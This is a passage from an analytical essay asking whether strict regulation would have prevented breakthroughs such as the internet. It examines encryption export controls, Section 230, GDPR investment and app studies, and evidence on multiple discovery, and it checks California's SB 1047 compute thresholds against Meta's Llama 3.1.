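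In the mid-1990s, long-distance companies paid about 3 cents a minute at each end of a call. If internet providers had paid that rate, a household online for 20 hours a month would have cost its provider an extra $36, when America Online was charging about $20 a month for unlimited use. Many households would have gone online less or waited. But the charge fell below one cent by about 2002, which would have cut the extra cost to less than $12. Universities and large companies mostly used dedicated lines and would have carried on. In Britain, France and Germany, households paid by the minute for local calls through most of the 1990s, and they went online later than Americans did. The charge could plausibly have delayed the internet's growth by a few years, but it is unlikely to have prevented it.

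These rules were strict for telephone companies, and they made it easier for everyone else to start something. A critic of regulation can answer that the government had protected AT&T's monopoly, so real deregulation in 1968 might have opened the network too. That is possible, but "light touch" usually describes a different policy.

### Restrictions that people worked around

The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for NSFNET, which linked American universities and research centres from the mid-1980s. Its acceptable use policy ruled out for-profit activity and extensive private business. This was a strict rule against the commercial activity for which people now praise the early internet. It had little lasting effect because it bound only people who used the government's network, much as the American ban on IVF funding bound only those who wanted federal money. Companies such as PSINet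 and UUNET built their own networks, and in 1991 commercial providers set up an exchange to pass traffic to each other without using NSFNET. Congress loosened the policy in 1992, and the NSF retired the backbone in 1995. The number of computers on the internet meanwhile rose from about 300,000 in late 1990 to 1.3 million in January 1993.

The encryption controls were harder to avoid because they bound every American exporter. Freethink's *Governing AGI* reports that officials capped exported software at 40-bit keys to keep foreigners from getting strong cryptography. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, too few to be secure even then. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a strong version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, cracked a message encrypted by the export version in about eight days, using idle time on roughly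 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

People found a lawful way around this rule too. Phil Zimmermann had written PGP, a strong encryption program, and in 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book. The controls covered disks but not books, so people abroad could buy the book, scan the pages and rebuild the program. By about 2000 the Clinton administration had relaxed the export controls and stopped trying to control encryption at home, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. Pessimists Archive's *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars* adds that the controls stunted the growth of American software companies in foreign markets.

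In a September 2026 essay, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, Sinofsky used this history to argue that the US government has a record of controlling technology and abusing it, citing encryption as an example. Encryption is a closer precedent for current AI policy than his imagined cap on chip speed, because the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's models in June, as Fortune's *The problem with US AI policy* (2026) reported.

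Export controls on encryption are still a poor example of a rule that prevented a breakthrough. They were in force throughout the 1990s, while Amazon, eBay and Yahoo grew. They weakened the security of people outside the United States and sent some business to foreign suppliers. The damage also outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade keys, which a modern computer breaks easily. Sinofsky's point about abuse doesn't depend on the controls having prevented a breakthrough, and this harm supports his wider distrust of such controls.

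Meredith Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, draws a different lesson from the same events. In a keynote published by Signal, she said that campaigners in the 1990s made a strategic mistake by trusting industry and seeing the government as the only threat to fundamental rights.

Congress also passed a strict law for the internet itself. The Communications Decency Act, which Clinton signed in 1996, made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to send minors indecent material online or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. A federal court blocked enforcement within months, and on 26 June 1997 the Supreme Court struck these provisions down in *Reno v. ACLU* because they violated the First Amendment. Cruz omits this episode when he credits Congress and the Clinton administration with deliberately leaving the internet alone.

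### Section 230 and the copyright safe harbours

Section 230 was part of the same act and survived. It was a response to two libel cases. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an online service, was not responsible for a newsletter it had not reviewed, just as a bookshop is not responsible for every book it sells. In 1995 a New York judge held its rival Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy removed offensive messages and so behaved like a publisher. A service that removed offensive posts therefore faced more legal risk than one that removed nothing. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse this. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and a service may remove material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. It gives no protection from federal criminal law or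 copyright claims.

Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, called his 2019 history of the provision *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. The argument that the provision was indispensable rests on cost. A site with millions of posts cannot check each one before it appears. If the site became liable once somebody complained, it would have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever people complained about. Deleting is cheaper, because defending one lawsuit costs more than almost any single post is worth to the site.

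Without Section 230, American courts would probably have treated websites like bookshops and news-stands, which can be liable for a libel once they know about it, rather than making them liable for everything. The realistic alternative to immunity was therefore liability after notice. This remained possible until November 1997, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 excluded it.

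Copyright allows a comparison within one country, because Congress chose a notice-based system for it in 1998. A host avoids damages only if it closes the accounts of repeat infringers and removes infringing material when the owner complains. YouTube became the largest video site in the world under that system, even though the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion in 2007. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, before Section 230 existed.

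The same system also provides the best evidence for defenders of Section 230. Veoh, a smaller video site, removed material on request, and Universal Music sued it anyway. A judge ruled for Veoh in 2009, but the company went bankrupt in early 2010, and its founder blamed the cost of the case. Immunity lets a judge dismiss a case early, before the defendant runs out of money.

Liability after notice would probably have let the large platforms survive, stopped some small ones and changed what all of them carried. Sites would have been most likely to remove harsh reviews and accusations against named people, since the target has a strong reason to complain and the site has little reason to fight. That would have hurt sites such as Yelp and helped some people whom anonymous users had defamed.

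### Checking Cruz's account

Cruz's version of the claim has several steps that can be checked separately. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said at two conferences in September 2025 that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" with a light-touch approach. He also said that Europe chose "heavy-handed prior approval" and that its economy, which was level with America's in 1993, fell far behind.

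On 1 July 1997 Clinton released the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. In the White House's accompanying *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), he directed the heads of departments and agencies to "be guided" by the Framework's five principles, the first of which was that the private sector must lead. Neither document was a law or an executive order, and the memorandum bound no company, court or state. It also came late, since Amazon had already sold shares to the public that May.

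Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defends the framework in Rinehart (2024), *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*. He says there is good evidence that American platforms flourished because the government kept to a few core tasks, including ensuring competition, protecting privacy and preventing fraud. Those tasks require rules. In the framework, the White House wanted online services to reach customers over telephone networks on "reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms". It also backed legislation on key recovery, a system that would let officials with legal authority decrypt messages, and warned that it would reconsider its hands-off privacy policy if companies failed to protect privacy. Congress passed a children's online privacy law the next year, and the Justice Department sued Microsoft for abusing its monopoly.

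The account of Europe matches the record less well. Within days of Clinton's announcement, European ministers meeting in Bonn issued a declaration on electronic commerce. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, described its work as consistent with both documents (W3C (1997)). In 2000 the European Union (EU) adopted its Electronic Commerce Directive, which forbids member states from requiring prior authorisation to offer an online service. The directive also protects hosts that remove illegal material once they know of it, and bars governments from making them monitor everything their users post.

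Two European policies come closer to what Cruz describes. The EU's 1995 data protection directive generally required companies to notify a regulator before processing personal data, and required regulators to examine risky processing in advance. American companies faced no equivalent burden, although notifying a regulator is easier than getting permission. Most EU countries also opened their telephone markets fully to competition only in 1998, after decades of state monopoly. If Cruz means the telephone monopolies, he has a fair point, but then part of the American advantage came from the FCC's strict regulation of telephone companies.

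Timing is also a problem for him. In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026), the journalist Jakub Kraus points out that most major EU technology rules arrived long after American companies had become dominant, with the partial exception of a 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications.

The last step, comparing the economies, depends heavily on the value of the euro. The World Bank's figures, rounded here, cover the EU's 27 current members in every year.

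| Year | Dollars per euro | US economy, $ trillion | EU economy, $ trillion | US compared with EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.17 (for the ECU, the euro's forerunner) | 6.9 | 6.7 | About level |
| 2000 | 0.92 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 41% larger |
| 2008 | 1.47 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 9% smaller |
| 2024 | 1.08 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 50% larger |

In 2008, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were all in business, the European economy was larger than the American one, measured in dollars. The dollar was weak that year and stronger later, so the later reversal does not show that European regulation worked better until 2008 and then failed.

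The American population also grew faster, by about 31 per cent between 1993 and 2024, compared with about 6 per cent in the 27 countries. If output per person had grown equally fast on both sides, the American economy would still have pulled ahead by about 23 per cent, roughly half of Cruz's gap. Converting the 2024 figures at the 1993 exchange rate and then allowing for population leaves a difference of about a tenth. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences in inflation. It also overstates western Europe's performance, because the 27 include countries that were recovering from communism in 1993 and have grown quickly since.

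Cruz's underlying idea has better support than his statistic. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, concluded in a 2024 report for the European Commission that, excluding the technology sector, EU productivity growth over the previous twenty years roughly matched America's. So the lack of large technology companies probably did hurt Europe's economy considerably. Draghi attributed that lack partly to regulation, and also to a fragmented market and a shortage of finance for growing companies.

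### Money and a single market

American start-ups had far more venture capital, money invested in young companies in return for a share of them. Before 1979 American pension funds mostly avoided it, because a federal law required them to invest prudently and it was unclear whether start-ups qualified. That year the Labor Department said the funds could invest in them. New money for venture funds rose from about $400 million in 1978 to more than $4 billion in 1986, when pension funds supplied over half of it. A supporter of light regulation can fairly claim this as a success, but it came from a change to pension rules and is little guide to how to regulate the internet.

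An American website could also reach some 260 million people who mostly shared a language, a currency and a body of federal law. Kraus thinks Cruz has a stronger point where there is no EU-wide policy, since a European company that wants to grow must then deal with 27 different sets of rules. But that argument implies that Europe needed more EU-wide law, and the 2000 directive was an attempt to provide some.

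Comparing America with Europe cannot separate these causes, because it is a comparison of only two cases. Economists have therefore looked for individual rules that changed on a known date for some companies but not others.

### A copyright ruling and cloud investment

In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Cablevision, a cable television company, could let customers record programmes on its computers instead of on a box at home. Film and television companies had sued, and a ruling for them would have threatened any service that stored customers' copies of copyrighted works. In a 2011 study, Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared venture investment in American cloud computing companies, which store and process other people's data, with that in similar European companies before and after the ruling. He adjusted for overall investment in information technology and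 estimated that the ruling added between $728 million and $1.3 billion to American investment over two and a half years.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members gained from the ruling, paid for the study, so its design deserves close scrutiny. The financial crisis worsened sharply six weeks after the ruling and may have affected European and American investors differently. Amazon had begun renting out computing power in 2006, so American cloud companies might have pulled ahead anyway. In a 2015 follow-up, Lerner and Greg Rafert also examined French and German rulings against similar services and found that investment there suffered. This is a useful check because the financial crisis would not explain that result.

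If the estimate is right, the ruling added only about 1 or 2 per cent to American venture investment, which came to something like $60 billion in those two and a half years. The opposite ruling might have slowed cloud storage of films and music, but most cloud computing has nothing to do with recording television.

### Investment after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. It cannot explain why Google is American, because Google was founded two decades earlier. But economists have studied it more closely than any earlier internet rule, and it shows what a strict rule can do to new companies.

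An earlier study by Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) does cover part of the relevant period, using surveys of 3.3 million people about nearly 10,000 online advertising campaigns. After European countries put the 2002 privacy directive into law, banner advertisements there became about 65 per cent less effective at getting people to say they would buy something, compared with advertisements elsewhere. Europeans who visited websites outside Europe responded much as before, which suggests that the rule was the cause. The study measured how well advertising worked, which affects how much a website might earn. It did not measure how many companies started.

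*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) provides the main evidence on start-ups, using difference-in-differences to compare EU and US deals. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 per cent and the money per deal by 39.6 per cent, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. ITIF (2018) then said that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent".

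The 50 per cent figure evidently comes from multiplying 0.824 by 0.604, which gives just under 0.5. But both numbers measure falls relative to the United States. If American investment had doubled while European investment stayed the same, the relative fall would also be 50 per cent. MediaPost also quotes a fall of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million a week in each country and technology category, which is about 15 per cent. The 50 and 15 per cent figures can both be right if the typical small deal shrank a lot while the few large deals stayed about the same size.

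Another weakness is that the GDPR also affects the comparison group. If an investor moves $10 million from a company in Berlin to one in Boston because of the law, Europe loses $10 million and America gains $10 million, so the estimated difference is $20 million, twice Europe's loss. But American companies with European customers must also obey the GDPR, which would make the estimate too small.

Jia and colleagues dealt with part of this in the journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by adding companies from the rest of the world to the comparison. They still found a relative fall, which AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* put at 36 per cent. The fall was largest for young companies, those that depended on data and those that sold to consumers. The effect was much smaller between 2016,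 when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when it began to apply.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), a team of four that included three economists from the earlier study, found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors made fewer and smaller investments in the EU after May 2018 and moved towards companies closer to home. They also joined more deals alongside European lead investors, which made up for some of the decline. European founders lost funding, but some of that money went to companies elsewhere. Neither study can show how many of the companies that went without money would have become important.

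### Apps after the GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tried to measure how many apps were never launched because of the law. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, but these had only about 3 per cent of all usage, so users lost little. More seriously, the number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

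Janßen and colleagues found new apps through Google's lists of similar apps, and saw only 44 per cent of them in the quarter of their release. An app released near the end of the study might therefore have been missing only because they had not found it yet. To make the counts comparable, they allowed the same amount of time for finding apps from each quarter, for example by counting only apps found within one quarter of release.

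Janßen and colleagues also asked whether the missing apps would have been any good. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 per cent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the total. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a costly rule would have discouraged only the weak ones. About 5 per cent of apps reach 100,000 installations within a year. With roughly 200,000 releases a quarter before the law, a 40 per cent fall would reduce the number of such apps from 10,000 a quarter to 6,000. By contrast, the French study of firms near 50 employees found that the burden fell on minor inventions and spared the major ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

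All of this depends on the GDPR having caused the fall, and the study has no control group. The law covers anyone who handles Europeans' data, so companies everywhere changed their apps. In the year after it took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 per cent of those by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law's worldwide reach could explain this, but so could some other worldwide cause, equally well.

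Google probably removed many of the apps, because it was clearing out low-quality ones at about that time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law applied. Thousands of separate developers are unlikely to have withdrawn them all on the same day. The total number of apps also fell far less in Apple's store than in Google's in 2018.

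Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's known purges of privacy-invading apps came well before or well after the law. They also found that apps asking for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that asked for none. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers are good evidence that the law had some effect, but the removals they describe fall far short of a third of all apps.

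The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, since releases on Apple's store also halved. But both declines began before the GDPR applied. Developers may have been preparing for it, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or the market may have been filling up after ten years of growth. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but nobody has measured well by how much.

Privacy improved a little. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, and part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues left the value of better privacy out of their estimate.

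An app with 100,000 installations is a modest success, but people who say that a rule would have prevented a breakthrough mean something more like WhatsApp. Testing whether the law prevented an app of that size would require tracking the few that reach hundreds of millions of users, but the data end in October 2019, 17 months after the law took effect.

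## Would someone else have made it? Evidence from multiple discovery

If the GDPR stopped a developer from launching a messaging app, users lost that kind of app only if nobody else launched one. Likewise, a rule that stops one inventor may only change who makes the breakthrough. Multiple discoveries, in which two or more people independently find the same thing at about the same time, can help us judge how likely it is that someone else would have made it. If they are common, most inventors probably had a rival close behind them.

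### Lists from the history books

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes sunspots, which four observers reported in 1611, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted filings to the patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and technology, and followed the usual account where historians disagreed.

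The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, for which he and Elinor Barber had collected 264 cases. He claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him, including those that only one person seems to have made. The law professor Mark Lemley similarly argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams working independently invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. On this view, a rule that stopped a single inventor would hardly ever have prevented a breakthrough.

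The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a type of invention with particular inventions. They listed four inventors of the telegraph, counting the partners Cooke and Wheatstone as one, but the four telegraphs were different machines. This difference matters for deciding who deserves credit, but much less for a prevention claim, since any of the four would have let people send messages by wire.

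A more serious problem is that the lists contain only discoveries that at least two people made, so they leave out those that one person made with nobody close behind and those that everybody missed. Merton accepted part of this criticism, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that remain "poorly identified". Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many competent researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders paid for only one or very few projects on a problem, the discovery might not come for some time. A rule that drove most researchers out of a field could have the same effect.

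Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is on the 1922 list. Mendel presented his results in 1865, hardly anyone noticed, and three botanists found the same patterns in 1900. If a rule had kept Mendel from breeding peas, genetics would probably have begun in 1900 anyway. But the case shows that a discovery can be within reach for 35 years before a second person makes it.

Michaël Bikard's *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013) describes a model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price that shows how multiples and missed discoveries can both be common. A thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have one hand on them, 264 have two or more, and 368 have none. Price noted that the pattern fits Merton's list, which happens to have 264 entries. Someone who looked only at the apples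 with two or more hands on them would think every apple was sure to be picked, when more than a third stayed on the tree.

The model also shows why the share of discoveries lost to a rule is usually smaller than the share of people it stops. If the rule keeps half the people away from the tree, the number of apples picked falls from 632 to about 394. The loss is only 38 per cent because some of the absent people would have reached for an apple that someone else picks anyway. But scientists, unlike the blindfolded people, try to reach for the best apples first.

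### Counting rivals in complete records

Bikard wanted a list of multiple discoveries that did not depend on historians' judgement. He started with 42,106 articles published in fifteen leading journals between 2000 and 2010, and searched for pairs of papers that these articles cited. The two papers had to share no authors and appear no more than a calendar year apart. More than half of the articles that cited either paper had to cite both, and every article he could check had to cite them side by side, for instance in the same bracket. This left 720 pairs, published 1.8 months apart on average. He has since published a set of 10,927 pairs of "idea twins", according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

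The method finds discoveries that other scientists credit to more than one team, which is only limited evidence that the teams worked independently. Bikard asked ten of the discoverers how they had made their discoveries. Nine mentioned the other paper without being prompted, and the tenth said that someone had stolen the idea. The method also can't be used to estimate how common multiple discoveries are, because it detects only heavily cited papers.

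In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how common multiple discovery is in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Journals require them to deposit a structure in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it, and the archive keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposited the same structure before either had released it, each had finished without seeing the other's result. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279, or about 5 per cent, were in a race of this kind.

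Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would publish first once a team had submitted its paper. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the actual chance was about 3 per cent. An inventor who says that someone else was about to make the same discovery may therefore be sincere but exaggerating.

The economist Matt Clancy compares this result with others in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of American scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the US patent office had to decide who was first when two inventors claimed the same thing. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, when inventors filed millions of successful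 applications, which puts the rate at about 0.02 per cent. This rate counts only cases in which both rivals filed, and an inventor who hears that someone else has a patent has little reason to file.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Another scientist would then be much less likely to make the discovery than Merton thought.

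For proteins, the calculation is probably too pessimistic. Hill and Stein's 3 per cent is the chance that a rival publishes during the few months between submission and publication, not over a whole year. If that gap is two to six months, 3 per cent implies a yearly rate of roughly 6 to 18 per cent. The chance that nobody finds the structure within 20 years would be about 30 per cent at the low rate and 2 or 3 per cent at the high one.

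An average rate also hides large differences between discoveries. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. Scientists can often tell which problems are important, and more of them work on those problems. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of making a discovery each year, the chance of waiting at least 20 years for it is only 12 per cent.

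Prevention claims are about major inventions, which Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines directly. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for other people who had attempted each one. He counted an attempt only if its basic mechanism could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copying. He left out Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, for example, because Hancock had first studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

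Potter found more than one effort for 105 of the inventions, or 55 per cent. For 72 of them, or 38 per cent, at least two people succeeded or came close. The first figure includes people who had only described an idea. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time.

These figures are far above the rates for ordinary papers and patents, but well short of Lemley's "almost all". They could be too low, because historians rarely hear of rivals who gave up after learning that someone else had succeeded. They could also be too high, because it is often hard to tell whether a second inventor knew about the first.

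### The case against inevitability

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks how different our technology would be if history ran again from an early point. He thinks path dependence, the influence of early events on where a process ends up, is probably strong. Inventors make new technologies largely by combining old ones, and there are far too many possible combinations to try them all. A technology that gets an early lead, often by luck, attracts more users and research, which extends its lead.

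Clancy also argues that only a small part of that huge space may be useful, and that people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. He concludes that policy can have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones would tend to appear eventually in some form. If he is right, it is much harder to defend the claim that a rule would have prevented the internet than the claim that it would have delayed the internet by ten years and changed its form.

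The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, argues that it is "overly simplistic" to infer inevitability from lists of multiples. Edison and his rivals could all work on the light bulb because they all knew about electricity. Mokyr asks whether anyone would have invented the bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and he thinks the answer is basically no. He identifies three points at which history could have gone differently. People might not acquire the knowledge, they might not turn it into a working technique, or their society might not adopt the technique.

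A rule's effect depends on whether it restricts an invention or the basic research behind it. A licence for selling light bulbs would have left the knowledge of electricity intact, and people elsewhere could have used it. A rule that stopped basic research on electricity everywhere would have removed the knowledge that every rival needed, and counting rival bulb makers would not measure that loss.

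Clancy describes two periods when politics cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent, and the subjects that the two sides studied became less similar. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different areas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, spent 20 years asking everyone in America who might help with a certain problem, and then learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on that type of problem.

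This is good evidence that a capable community can miss something for decades. It is weaker evidence about major results, because when Soviet mathematicians arrived in America after 1990, the number of papers published there and the citations to those papers changed little. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached America, or Americans had found them independently.

### Which rivals count

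A rival can replace a blocked inventor only if the rule does not also block the rival. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both applied for patents on integrated circuits in 1959, but they worked for American companies, so an American ban would have covered them both. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s, and no single government could have stopped both of them. A list of multiple discoveries would count each pair once, even though the jet engine was much less vulnerable to any one country's rules.

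Sinofsky's imagined cap on chip speed has the same problem as the ban on integrated circuits. Texas Instruments had a working single-chip processor in 1971, the year Intel began selling its first, and an American cap would have applied to both companies.

The delay a rule causes depends on how many rivals it also stops. Suppose independent rivals would complete an invention at a steady average rate of one every four years. If a rule stops only the original inventor, the expected delay is four years. If it also stops half of the rivals, the rest would complete the invention at a rate of one every eight years, so the expected delay doubles to eight years. In general, if rivals outside the rule would complete the invention at a rate of *r* a year, the average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance of waiting more than *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

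| Share of rivals under the rule | Expected delay | Chance of waiting more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8% |
| Half | 8 years | 29% |
| Three quarters | 16 years | 54% |
| Nine tenths | 40 years | 78% |
| All | As long as the rule lasts | 100%, if the rule lasts that long |

As the rule covers a larger share of rivals, the delay rises slowly at first and then very fast. Covering half of them instead of none adds four years, while covering nine tenths instead of three quarters adds 24. Anyone claiming that a rule would have prevented a breakthrough therefore needs to know where the rivals worked as well as how many there were.

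If legislators repeal the rule after five years and the original inventor then finishes at once, the expected delay with half the rivals covered falls from eight years to 3.7. A rule may also slow the rivals it covers rather than stop them. If the covered half works at half speed, the expected delay without repeal is about 5.3 years.

Such a calculation requires guessing the rate, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one rival every 2 years or one every 20. The expected delay is the average of 2 and 20, or 11 years. Averaging the two rates instead, 0.5 and 0.05 a year, gives 3.6 years, which is far too short.

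Rules can also spread, because a government that adopts a strict rule is often responding to an alarm that other governments share. The 1974 pause in gene splicing was international, and both Britain and the United States tightened their drug rules after thalidomide. A rival abroad who is free of a rule at first may be under the same one two years later. But a strict rule can also send researchers and money to countries without one, so that rivals there make the discovery sooner.

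Rivals must also be able to succeed without the blocked inventor's help, but the Melbourne IVF team, for example, had learned from Edwards and Steptoe.

### When few people can afford to try

In 2012 two teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, announced that they had found a particle called the Higgs boson. They had built separate detectors and analysed their data separately, so this looks like a multiple discovery. But both teams depended on the same particle accelerator, so a single decision to close it would have stopped both.

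The United States had begun to build a more powerful accelerator in Texas, partly to find the Higgs. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion. If it had opened around 2000, as planned, physicists might have found the particle about ten years earlier. Congress made a spending decision, not a rule, but it had the same effect on the science as a ban on that one project. The discovery came late, in Europe, and it came at all because one other group of governments was willing to pay for a machine that could find the particle.

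Assuming that discoveries arrive at a steady rate gives poor estimates of delay for expensive projects, which may have one rival or none. A rival who has not started yet must first raise the money and build the equipment. If that takes fifteen years, the delay can't be only four. A successful project also helps others raise money by proving that the breakthrough is possible, so a rule that blocks it makes their fundraising harder.

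Someone who independently has the same idea may not have the money to develop it. In the 1960s, Paul Baran in California and Donald Davies in Britain independently worked out packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data. If an American rule had silenced Baran, Davies would still have had the idea. But Davies could build only a small network at his own laboratory, because the British authorities did not pay for the national one he proposed. The US Defense Department paid for a network that crossed the country. A rule that stopped the Defense Department's project would probably have delayed the internet more than one that stopped either inventor.

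Having many rival teams does little to protect a breakthrough from a rule that applies to the whole field. In 2020 more than 150 teams were looking for a COVID-19 vaccine, so a rule that stopped only one of them would hardly have mattered. But if every large country had required an extra year of trials, all the teams would have been delayed.

### The most exposed breakthroughs

Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance people see only afterwards. Few researchers work on them, so if one gives up, it may be a very long time before someone else tries. Potter partly disagrees. Multiple discovery is common across his whole list, which includes inventions whose value was obvious in advance, such as the miners' safety lamp, and discoveries whose value became clear only later, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate the two kinds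 and compare them.

Accidental discoveries are probably exposed in the same way. Lemley says that inventions made by only one person often come from an accident or an experimental error. Nobody else is looking for the result, as with the slip in Brussels that led to sperm injection.

A single rule is most likely to prevent or greatly delay a breakthrough when only a few organisations can attempt it, they all work in one country or depend on one piece of equipment, and other countries are likely to copy the rule. It is least likely to do so when many people in several countries want the result and can afford to pursue it. Several inventors in more than one country were working on the telephone and the aeroplane, which people who warn against regulation often cite. Those examples are weak evidence that a rule would have prevented a breakthrough permanently, although a rule that discouraged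 most of the inventors could still have delayed them by years.

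## Claims about AI laws, checked against model releases

Large AI models may be vulnerable to a single rule because few organisations can afford to train the biggest ones, and many of those organisations are in California. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The claim that a Californian law would have stopped an important model is therefore plausible enough to check, and we can do so by comparing the text of a real bill with the record of model releases.

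### Llama 3.1 and the text of SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent catastrophes involving very large AI models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both chambers in late August 2024. It covers a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covers a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

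The developer of a covered model would have had to protect it from theft, write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut down the copies under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

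Critics of California's SB 1047 worried about its effect on companies such as Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models so that anyone could download, run and modify them. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and that week *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, called it by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, or 38 per cent of the bill's threshold. The newsletter put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so training Llama 3.1 would have cost something like $38 million. The model met neither condition, so a claim that SB 1047 would have directly prevented its release is false.

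Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, wrote to Wiener that August that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1, exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and Meta had trained Llama from scratch. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations, the bill's main threshold. No known model exceeded that threshold when Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter.

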